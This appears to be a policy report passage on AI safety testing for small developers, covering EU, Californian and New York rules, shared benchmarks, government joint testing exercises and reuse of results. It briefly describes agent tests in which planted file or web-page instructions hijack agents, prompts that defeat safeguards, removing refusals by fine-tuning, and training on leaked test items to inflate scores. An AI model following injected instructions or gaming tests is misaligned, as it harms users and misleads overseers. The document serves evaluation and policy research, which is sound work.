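A small or medium-sized enterprise has fewer than 250 staff and either up to €50 million in annual turnover or up to €43 million in assets. A small mid-cap exceeds those limits but has fewer than 750 staff and either up to €150 million in turnover or up to €129 million in assets, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Under the amended EU AI Act, both groups can use simplified documentation for high-risk systems and face lower maximum fines. The amendment postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028 and gave member states until August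 2027 to open their regulatory sandboxes.

None of this changes the testing duties for general-purpose models, or the fines for breaking them. A company with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €300,000 for breaking most of the rules on high-risk systems, the lower of 3% of turnover and €15 million. For breaking the rules on general-purpose models, the maximum is the higher of those two amounts, €15 million, which is more than the company's turnover. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to demand the maximum from such a company.

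The Commission says in its guidelines that it will make allowances for the fact that outside evaluation is still developing and methods may be inconsistent. It will also give particular consideration to companies that had not released a model with systemic risk before August 2025.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These larger companies must publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, and summarise the results when they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use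 any.

A company above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold has lighter duties. It must publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and also has two tiers, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the original version defined a large developer as one with more than $100 million in total computing costs for frontier models, and that lawmakers planned to replace this threshold with California's $500 million in revenue.

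The change helps well-funded start-ups. A company that spent $140 million on one training run but had almost no sales would have been a large developer under the original definition but isn't under the new one. A young company can have that much to spend, as Thinking Machines Lab did with its $2 billion.

The company with the 30-billion-parameter model is exempt from both laws, whatever its revenue, but this could change. New York's financial regulator has broad power to write further rules, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits. But federal lawmakers circulated a draft bill in June that would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to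 Pillsbury.

### The White House framework

The federal government has a voluntary testing scheme based on a capability threshold. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks and related skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order prohibits using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

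Officials finished the framework in August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House decided not to publish it. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly, according to people familiar with the text cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It will probably leave out companies with less advanced systems. The process was still voluntary in September, according to Curi.

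The framework therefore places no duty on small developers, but it also gives them little help. A small developer can't check its own model against the criteria, because they are secret, and it doesn't qualify for the government's review if it plans to publish the weights. That exclusion is strange in a security programme, since nobody can recall weights once they are published.

### Demands from customers and insurers

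A small developer that is exempt from all these laws may still have to test its model to sell it, because a customer such as a bank or hospital can make test results a condition of the contract. A developer that refuses loses the sale but is not fined.

Sometimes a developer needs to test because of its customer's legal duties. Under the AI Act, a bank that builds a system to assess loan applications is the provider of a high-risk system and must show that it works properly. The bank and the supplier of the underlying model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the supplier will provide. Free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, but general-purpose models are not. Once the high-risk rules apply, even a small model developer may need to answer detailed questions about testing. Some high-risk systems, including certain biometric ones,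 also need an assessment by an approved outside body.

Government buyers can have a similar effect. In April 2025 the White House's budget office told federal agencies to test AI before using it for decisions with serious consequences. An agency that can't do all the testing itself will probably ask the seller for evidence.

Insurers are also becoming more cautious about AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company whose policy includes such an exclusion may need separate cover, and the insurer offering it can ask for test results before setting a price.

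These demands don't fill the gap in the law, because customers have little reason to pay for tests of dangers that mostly threaten other people.

### Should small developers be exempt?

The main argument for exemptions is that much of the cost of testing is fixed, so it burdens the smallest companies most. Requiring every developer to test could drive those companies out of the market and leave it to the developers with the most powerful models.

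Thoroughly testing all small developers' models could waste evaluators' time. Most of these models are weaker than ones that anyone can already download, so the tests would find little new danger.

The argument against exemptions is that a dangerous ability gets cheaper to develop over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and the cost of training it would fall from $140 million to $14 million even if chips got no cheaper. The estimate is uncertain, and the tenfold drop could plausibly take anywhere from about one and a half to four years.

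The delay before an ability becomes freely available is much shorter. The UK AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on hacking tasks and found a delay of four to seven months. A 30-person company can download such an open model and adapt it, but the figures don't show that it can train one from scratch, because neither of the two open models in the comparison came from a small developer.

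The EU's computing thresholds are weakest for adapted models. Training away a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the original computing power, yet it can make the model much more dangerous. The Commission could still argue that such a change significantly alters the model's systemic risk, since the one-third rule is only a guide. The thresholds are also weak for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger one's outputs, because the computing power used to train the stronger model doesn't have to count toward the small model's total.

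A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ operations in the following months. Some of their developers will have to test models that are no longer near the frontier. Raising the threshold would help those developers, but it would also exempt more of the models below it, which keep getting more capable.

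A better rule would require every developer of a general-purpose model to run a short, cheap set of tests and compare the results with those of publicly available models. Only a model that matched or beat those models in a dangerous field would need the full tests. The Commission has said it will look for capability measures that smaller companies can apply fairly easily, but so far only for deciding which models count as general-purpose.

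This rule would cost most small developers a few thousand dollars if they could use existing question sets. It would work only if developers tried hard to bring out their models' abilities, because a careless test could make a dangerous model look weak. A regulator would need to set a minimum level of effort and check some of the results.

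## How would shared testing criteria help, and who should write them?

Shared testing criteria can spare a small developer much of the work of choosing and preparing tests, but not the cost of running them. The more details the parties agree on, the more work the developer saves. Two customers who both want "a cybersecurity test" may still want different tasks or different ways of running them, but if they agree on both, the developer has most of the information it needs.

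### Five layers of agreement

An agreement can cover up to five layers, and each removes a different cost.

| Layer | Example | Cost it removes | What the developer still pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk or ability | Breaking into a company network | Specialists' time to decide which dangers matter | Finding a way to measure them |
| Tasks | 40 hacking exercises | Writing and checking the tasks | Preparing and running them |
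| Procedure | Scaffold, token limit, number of attempts | Trial runs to find good settings, and tests of competitors' models | Computing power and staff time |
| Report format | A fixed list of settings and results | Rewriting the same results for each customer | Keeping complete records |
| Pass mark | At most one harmful answer in 1,000 | Arguing with each customer about what is good enough | Fixing and retesting a model that fails |

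Suppose the 30-person company from the earlier example has ten customers who all want evidence of its model's coding skill. If each customer picks a different benchmark, and each benchmark takes a week to prepare, the company spends ten weeks on preparation instead of the one week it would need if they agreed on the tasks. An agreed procedure also lets the company compare its score with those its competitors have published, so it doesn't have to test their models itself. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $4,400 per model, that saves about $13,200 for three competitors.

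With a pass mark, the company would know before training what its model has to achieve. The pass mark is also the hardest layer to agree on, because people who accept the same scores can still disagree about how much harm is acceptable.

### AILuminate: an open working group's benchmark

AILuminate, a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, covers every part of shared testing criteria except the pass mark. MLCommons, a nonprofit that grew out of a project to measure computing speed, developed it with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and bad medical or legal advice. A written standard defines each hazard and what counts as an unacceptable answer. A group of specialised models marks the answers, and people check a small share of the marks. The chatbot gets a grade from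 Poor to Excellent for each hazard and another overall, but customers must decide which grade is acceptable.

MLCommons offers developers four versions of its test, according to *Technical Users*. The free demo has 1,200 prompts, and the two practice tests have 12,000 each. The official test uses 12,000 secret prompts and is the only one whose results a developer can publish under the MLCommons name.

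Running any of these tests is cheap. If answers average 300 tokens, 12,000 answers come to 3.6 million tokens, which would cost $180 even at GPT-6 Astra's output price. The longer tests are much better at ruling out rare failures. If the prompts are spread evenly over the 12 hazards, the official test has 1,000 for each, so a result with no failures puts the failure rate for that hazard below about 0.3%. The demo test has only 100 for each, so the same result puts the failure rate below 3%.

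Small companies could help write AILuminate because anyone could join its working group. The group made design decisions by consensus and divided the work among eight teams with volunteer leaders. Contributors came from Google, Meta and Nvidia, and from smaller companies such as the mid-sized Canadian developer Cohere and the small firm PRISM Eval. The group's three chairs came from Google, Stanford University and Eindhoven University of Technology.

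Getting into the first published results was harder. MLCommons chose the vendors of greatest public interest and let sponsors choose to be included, according to its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. Coverage has since grown to 109 models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model did worse when testers used prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. The original benchmark covers only single questions and answers. It measures refusals, which users can remove from an open-weight model, so its grade can't replace a dangerous-capability test.

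MLCommons (2026) has announced an assurance programme with a benchmarking service for developers and a simple risk label for buyers. A respected label could save a small company from answering many questionnaires, but buyers might treat it as a pass mark. The programme's backers also include Google and Microsoft, which sell models it could grade.

### What government institutes found when they tested together

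The international network of government AI institutes has concentrated on testing procedure. In its pilot exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore measured accuracy at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

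The teams exchanged code and transcripts and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how long that text could be. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the gap came instead from the prompts. The American team scored 82.7 with detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, while Singapore and Britain used basic instructions and scored 77.5 and 73.3. None of the teams had made a mistake, because they had agreed only on a broad strategy and left the prompts to each institute. A difference of this size can easily mislead a small developer that compares its own score with a published one. Sharing the test code would prevent more of these problems than sharing a written description of the method.

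#### Testing agents in nine languages

The network's third exercise dealt with agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on work by institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other hacking.

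For fraud and leaks, Singapore adapted tasks from public benchmarks and Kenya wrote new ones, for a total of 156 tasks per language. Some asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained malicious instructions. In a third group, the request was innocent but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password.

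The institutes translated the tasks and parts of the simulated tools from English into eight languages. Singapore then ran two models as agents, once per language. People at the institutes marked every attempt using a common guide, and two other models marked the same attempts separately.

The larger agent passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%. With 156 tasks, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about ±8 points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

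The pass rates also mixed safety with skill. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused, but also if it couldn't use the tools, which happened in about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Lack of skill could also make a model look safer. The smaller model scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English on tasks about leaks, and the Canadian team suspected that it was just worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. A small developer could see its model's safety score fall as the model improves, even if it refuses harmful requests as often as before.

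Annotators using the same guide still judged attempts differently. They disagreed about whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and some were quicker than others to label an attempt impossible to judge. The Canadian analysis gives the larger agent a pass rate of 57% in English, while the French analysis gives 60%, possibly because the two teams treated unclear attempts differently.

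The judge models disagreed with people even more often, on 15% to 41% of attempts depending on the judge and the language, and they were usually more lenient. One of the agent's tasks was to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified it as harmless. The usual check of a judge's marks against human ones therefore has to cover each language the developer cares about.

#### Testing agents' hacking skills

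In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from Intercode. The standard procedure allowed ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The teams then changed one setting at a time.

Most of the changes made little difference. Raising the limit to 5 million tokens led to almost no additional solved tasks. Results became steadier over the first five attempts but hardly any steadier over the next five, so using five attempts instead of ten would have halved the bill with little loss of reliability. That saving is worth sharing with other developers, but the same limits may not suit newer models, which make better use of extra tokens.

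Faults in the tests mattered more. A keyword search found signs of a broken test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this typo alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. When many developers share a set of tasks, one person can fix such an error for all of them, but until then it distorts every developer's score.

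#### The network's guidance

Government institutes ran these exercises, and small developers had no formal role in the testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed in July 2026 with guidance for third-party evaluators, including those with little money. It recommends always marking different models' answers in the same way, but allows evaluators to adjust prompts and settings for each model if they want to measure the most that model can do. It also recommends that they record every setting, including which company hosted the model, because hosts sometimes run a model in a degraded form.

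The guidance leaves open the two questions that matter most to a small developer: whether a test version that uses less computing power counts as good practice, and which steps to put first when money is short. France's institute has partly answered the second by advising evaluators to decide what result would change the next decision, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Until the network settles the first question, a customer can reject a shortened test as substandard, however well the developer chose its questions.

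### Criteria for evaluators, management and incidents

Other agreements cover the conditions under which tests are done. Members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, wrote the AEF-1 standard for third-party evaluations. SecureBio, which helped write it, explains how it applies the standard. It tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and also asks for a version without safety training. It never accepts payment that depends on the result, and it controls the analysis and the wording of its report. The developer can have confidential business information removed, but not unfavourable findings.

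AEF-1 could save a small developer from negotiating these terms with each evaluator. However, evaluators wrote it, and it has so far been used mainly in work with the largest companies. METR and the research organisation Transluce are among the early adopters. No one has yet shown that two evaluators who follow AEF-1 would reach the same finding, because it governs their independence and openness more than their methods.

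The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have the same access as a frontier company's highly privileged employees. A 30-person company could grant this access quickly, but it might have to open almost all of its systems to one outsider, and supporting several evaluators at once would take up much of its staff's time.

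*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The standard covers what a test measured, how the developer ran it and how the results affected decisions. McCaslin, Alaga and their colleagues come from research and evaluation organisations such as METR, SecureBio and Stanford. A developer can use the standard as a checklist, though completing it doesn't make a weak test stronger.

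#### ISO and European standards

International standards are more general. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, but, as MLCommons points out, it has no measurements to show whether a particular model is safe enough. Another ISO/IEC document gives guidance on evaluating the quality of AI systems but leaves out exact metrics and thresholds because these vary between systems, according to the AI Standards Hub. A company could follow both documents and still not know which tests to run.

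NIST is preparing a draft that could become an ISO/IEC standard on AI testing. It will help organisations design their own tests instead of prescribing methods. Small companies can comment on such drafts, but national standards bodies vote on ISO standards, so a company's influence depends on joining or persuading its national delegation.

The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems. These will mainly help companies that sell products such as recruitment software. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the EU's code of practice requires evaluations to be reproducible by others, measure what they are meant to measure, and produce results that hold outside the test. These requirements are sensible, but they don't include an agreed set of tasks.

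#### The Open Secure AI Alliance's guidelines

The Open Secure AI Alliance's 2026 guidelines, called SAFE, cover incident reports, though they are sometimes grouped with testing criteria. An organisation would confidentially report a security breach, a misbehaving agent or a near miss, and the alliance would look for recurring failures. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

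The Linux Foundation published SAFE as a proposal in August 2026, without trial results, and invited anyone to comment on the code-sharing site GitHub. It could eventually help testers choose which risks to test for, because repeated incidents would show which failures they have missed. This would be especially useful to small developers, which see few incidents of their own. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined by August, so reports about the most widely used models could be missing.

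### Do common tests stop working?

Once a test becomes important, developers have a reason to train on it. Evaluators usually respond by hiding the questions. NIST's new evaluation programme keeps its data in an isolated environment, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). SecureBio keeps a separate set of tasks that it never shares, and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the shared tasks. A model that does much better on the shared tasks was probably trained on them or something very similar. SecureBio also gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't train on the tasks their models failed.

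When test questions are hidden, a developer depends on whoever holds them, and a small company may wait a long time to be tested. The first phase of NIST's programme will accept only a very limited number of outside tests and models, according to ExecutiveGov. AILuminate's practice prompts partly solve this problem, because a developer can prepare on its own and take the hidden test once. However, the practice and hidden prompts come from the same pool, so training on the practice prompts may raise the hidden test score without making the chatbot safer in general.

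Testing criteria also go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI reports that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI, and that tests meant to last for years now become too easy within months. An ISO standard usually takes about three years to write, so a set of tasks chosen at the start would probably be useless by the end.

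Some layers, however, need updating more often than others. A definition of cyberattack risk can last for years, while the tasks change every few months. A slow standards committee could therefore define the risks and the report, and a smaller group could update the tasks and settings. Each set of tasks should have a version number and an expiry date, after which customers stop accepting new results from it. Retesting after expiry costs small developers money. The group could reduce that cost by running several well-known models on both the old and new versions so that everyone can see how the scores correspond.

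### Do tests for the largest models fit smaller ones?

A test that challenges the strongest models may reveal little about weaker ones. In the joint hacking exercise, both models succeeded in about a tenth of their attempts at Cybench and more than half at Intercode. A developer whose model fails nearly every task has paid for a long test and learned only that the model is not very good at hacking. That may be enough to decide on a release, but a much shorter test could have shown this.

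Large developers also see a need for different tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asks NIST to put guidance on advanced general-purpose AI in a separate appendix, because some of the practices are less relevant to other AI. This would help smaller developers if it limited expensive requirements to the models that need them, but would hurt them if customers came to expect any serious company to follow the appendix.

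A better arrangement is for developers to test for the same risk and use the same marking rules, but with tasks at several levels of difficulty so that they can test in stages. Specialised models also need their own tasks. AILuminate, for example, requires a chat-style interface, so it would not suit a model that predicts how molecules behave.

### Who can afford to sit on the committee?

Taking part in standard-setting is usually free or cheap, but it takes time. Following all eight AILuminate teams would take one person four days a week if each team took half a day. That is 2.7% of the working time of a 30-person company, and 0.03% for a company with 3,000 employees. The larger company will therefore attend more meetings and write more of the drafts, even if nobody intends to exclude the smaller one.

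Reserving seats for small companies is one way to give them a say in the criteria. MLCommons divides the seats on its board among academics, small companies and large companies. EU law requires the European standards bodies to make it easier for small companies to take part. The EU also helps fund an association, Small Business Standards, that sends experts to committees on behalf of small companies. Sharing an expert costs each company very little, so this is more useful than a reserved seat that nobody fills.

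Giving small developers seats on the committee doesn't guarantee that the criteria will work for them. The committee could learn more by having two or three of them try a draft on their own models and report how many hours and dollars it took. In the joint exercises, teams found misnamed files and incompatible answer formats only when they ran the tests. A trial with small developers would similarly expose requirements that only a company with a large evaluation team could meet.

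### When competitors agree on criteria

Competitors who agree on how to test their products may face antitrust challenges. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

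The lawsuit is about the pace of development, not agreement on a test. American courts usually weigh a technical standard's benefits against its harm to competition. If several companies measure models' hacking ability the same way, each can still decide what to release, when and at what price. A joint promise to withhold every model that scores below a pass mark is legally riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. The companies should also avoid exchanging prices or release dates while they discuss tests.

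Small developers have more to fear from a standard that keeps them out. In 1980, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic pipes. The proposal lost by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Allied Tube, one of the steel pipe makers, was not immune from antitrust law. Frontier developers could similarly fill a standards committee with their supporters and require tests that only they can afford.

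Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance without an exemption would also suit small developers, because an exemption might protect large companies that wrote unfair criteria, while clear guidance would help small companies join working groups even if they can't afford antitrust lawyers. American law already gives standards organisations some protection from antitrust damages if their procedures are open and balanced, but this protection doesn't cover the companies that take part.

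### Different authors for different layers

Thurnherr and colleagues propose choosing who writes each evaluation by first identifying who is capable of it and then who is suitable. AI companies often have the skill and information but also a conflict of interest. The same reasoning can apply to each layer of shared criteria.

Governments are best placed to define risks to national security, because they have secret information about attackers. Independent researchers and evaluators should write the tasks, with governments' help where the material is dangerous. Developers of all sizes should help with the procedure and the report format, since they know what is practical and have less opportunity to excuse their own products there than in defining risks or writing tasks.

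A regulator or legislature that answers to the people at risk should set the pass mark for dangers to the public. Each customer can set its own pass mark for ordinary performance, because a bank and a hospital can reasonably want different things from the same model. Developers should not set the pass mark in either case.

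## Can a model be tested once and the result used by everyone?

One test can serve many users if they run the same version of the model in much the same way as the evaluator did. For example, a bank and a hospital can share a result on how well an open model writes code. If the hospital then fine-tunes its copy, gives it new tools or uses it in another language, the result becomes weaker evidence of how that copy behaves, and a reassuring safety score can be badly wrong.

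### From a test to a reusable result

Suppose several customers want to rely on one test of the 30-person company's open-weight model. To identify the version it tested, the evaluator can compute a hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one parameter. Each customer computes the hash of its own copy, and if the codes match, it has the model the evaluator tested. Customers who use a model only over the internet can't do this and have to trust the provider's version label.

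The evaluator has to agree on the procedure with future users before running the test, because a customer who wants to know whether the model succeeds eight times in a row can't find out from a record of one attempt.

During the run, the evaluator records every setting, including which company hosted the model. It also saves the item-level outputs, meaning each question, the model's full answer and the mark. Later users can learn things the evaluator never looked for. A hospital, for example, could pick out the medical questions from a general benchmark, or re-mark the answers by a stricter rule, without running the model again.

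Next, someone other than the evaluator checks the record. A program can confirm that it is complete, and a person can re-mark a random sample. If 10% of the marks are wrong, a sample of 30 will include at least one wrong mark about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 26%. Re-marking can't reveal that the evaluator tested the wrong model, so the checker should also rerun a few questions.

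The evaluator can publish the whole record, or publish the score and give the rest only to users who accept restrictions. It also sets an expiry date. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists triggers that would suit this purpose. Companies that sign the code must update their report on a model with systemic risk if, for example, they train the model further, give it more tools or more computing power per answer, or learn of a serious incident with a similar model. Better testing methods can also require an update. A result can therefore expire even if the model file has not changed, because a new scaffold or a better test may bring out abilities that the old test missed.

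### Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever is a common format and public database meant to make test results reusable. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched it in February 2026, according to the coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*.

Each record is a machine-readable file showing who ran the test and whether that was the model's developer or an outsider. It also identifies the model and describes how the evaluator accessed it, the settings, and what the score means, including whether a higher number is better. An optional second file holds the outputs for each test item. Free converters translate results from three widely used testing programs, including the UK institute's Inspect, so a small developer can contribute without retyping anything.

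By August 2026 the database held about 230,000 results, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. In May, *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reported 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Five companies made 23 of the 24 systems with the most results, so a customer comparing models from small developers may find few results. The format works best for text tests of a single model and only partly supports tests with images or several agents.

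#### What the merged results revealed

Putting results in one place exposed contradictions. LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, has two scores on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, because two teams ran it with different testing software. Every Eval Ever keeps both scores. Contributors can attach a correction to an accepted record or retract it, but they can't delete or overwrite it. Users can see the conflict but have to decide for themselves which score to trust.

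Some results conflict because different measurements share a name. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and a lower score is better. Batzner and colleagues calculated it for Llama-2-7B in two ways. The model scored 5.47 when they averaged over tokens and 8.79 when they averaged over words, although its predictions were identical. A developer that compared its own score per word with a competitor's score per token would wrongly conclude that its model was worse.

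The researchers also reran three models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM and compared the results question by question with the official records. Most matched. On one factual benchmark, about 92% of the scores were identical, and ordinary randomness in the models' answers could explain the rest. In another test, the official record contained empty answers from one model, scored as zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. A user who saw only the official average would have mistaken a technical fault for a lack of ability.

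Many records lack the details users need to find such faults. The company or platform that hosted the model is missing from 98% of the results. This is partly because the database accepts incomplete records, which lets it include older, poorly documented results. The database is therefore good for finding earlier tests and spotting suspicious scores, but a hospital shouldn't choose a model based on a record with most of its settings blank.

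### How much would five users save?

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a frontier laboratory, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run much the same test. Suppose five users want a PaperBench result for the same model, and each run costs $9,500. Five separate runs would cost $47,500. If the users share one run and each spends $1,000 checking it, the total is $14,500 ($9,500 + 5 × $1,000), a saving of $33,000, or 69%.

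The $1,000 is an assumption, but it would buy a reasonable check. Re-marking one paper with the benchmark's usual judge model costs $66, so each user could re-mark 15 of the 20 papers or rerun the whole test on two. If users split the papers, re-marked four each and shared the results, they would cover all 20 for $264 each.

If n users share the result of one run that costs C, and each spends K to check it, the total cost is C + n × K, instead of the n × C it would cost for each to do their own run. The table shows how the PaperBench figures change with the number of users.

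| Users | Separate runs | One shared run plus checks | Shared cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $19,000 | $11,500 | $5,750 |
| 5 | $47,500 | $14,500 | $2,900 |
| 20 | $190,000 | $29,500 | $1,475 |
| 100 | $950,000 | $109,500 | $1,095 |

As more users join, the cost per user approaches the cost of the check. If each user insists on a check that is nearly as thorough as a new run, most of the saving is lost. With five users, sharing no longer saves money when a check costs more than $7,600. Sharing also makes little sense for cheap tests. AILuminate's 12,000 answers cost about $180 to generate, so a $1,000 check would cost more than running the test again.

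The five users also lose precision by sharing one run. The score is noisy, and averaging five separate runs would have cut its standard error by more than half. They could spend part of the saving on repeat runs. Four shared runs plus the checks would cost $43,000, still less than five separate runs, and every user would get the average of all four.

Someone also has to pay for the test before anyone can use the result. If each user waits for another to do so, nobody runs the test, so the users need to agree beforehand on how to split the cost. The developer could pay instead, but then the users would have more reason to check the result carefully.

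*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. This is plausible for tests that involve training a model, which are almost impossible to shorten. It is doubtful for other agent benchmarks, where developers can cut the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 by dropping the easiest and hardest tasks, and can still reuse the results.

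### When does a result carry over to a changed model?

#### Fine-tuning

Safety test results often no longer apply after a model is fine-tuned. This matters to small developers, who often start from a model that someone else has tested and would benefit from reusing the results. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested this on six small open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*.

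The researchers wrote 1,000 harmless questions and answers with the help of another model, checked that none was about safety, and translated them into eight languages. They then fine-tuned each model on one language at a time and repeated the process with different random seeds and settings. This produced 357 models, including the originals. Each was given 440 harmful requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, in English and in the language of its fine-tuning, and a judge model marked whether it had complied.

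The effect varied greatly by model and language. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B on English material barely changed how often it complied with harmful requests in English, but fine-tuning it on the same material in Portuguese quadrupled its compliance with harmful requests in Portuguese. Fine-tuning often doubled the smaller Gemma-3-1B's compliance. Qwen3-0.6B mostly became less compliant, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so fine-tuning may have damaged it. Changes in general ability didn't reliably predict changes in safety, so a developer can't assume that its model is still safe because its benchmark scores haven't dropped.

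The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the main experiment used unusually strong fine-tuning. But safety also changed in a test with gentler settings, and other studies have found large effects in bigger models. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with two versions that other developers had adapted for medicine. The original scored 1.6 on a measure of unsafe responses to high-risk medical requests, while the adapted versions scored 4.8 and 61.2. A customer who relied on the original's score would have slightly underestimated the first version's score and greatly underestimated the second's.

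Even copies of a model fine-tuned in the same way can differ in safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on identical data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one copy complied with 73% of the SORRY-Bench requests and another with 82%, a gap of about 40 requests, though chance variation in the answers may explain part of it. Safety declined much less when they fine-tuned the model on answers it had written itself, so the new content in the training data seems to matter more than fine-tuning itself.

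The size of these changes is uncertain because the measurements are flawed. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models sometimes respond to harmful requests with incoherent text, which automatic judges score unreliably. The choice of benchmark and judge could change whether fine-tuning appeared to make a model safer. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, a study of 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, found that models often improved on some safety tests and got worse on others.

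A developer should therefore repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, use more than one benchmark, and read a sample of the answers. Generating 440 answers of 300 tokens each would cost less than $7, even at GPT-6 Astra's output price. The original developer's results are still useful as a baseline for measuring the change.

#### New scaffolds and languages

A new scaffold can raise or lower an agent's score. Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce published research. Switching from the benchmark's own scaffold to Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another. Users therefore can't correct an old score by adding a fixed number of points for a better scaffold. In a dangerous-capability test, the old score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

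The government institutes found in their joint exercise that results for one language are similarly unreliable for another. A company that sells a chatbot in Portugal could reuse an English coding score, because programming languages are the same everywhere. But it should test refusals in Portuguese.

### The EU's rule on similar models

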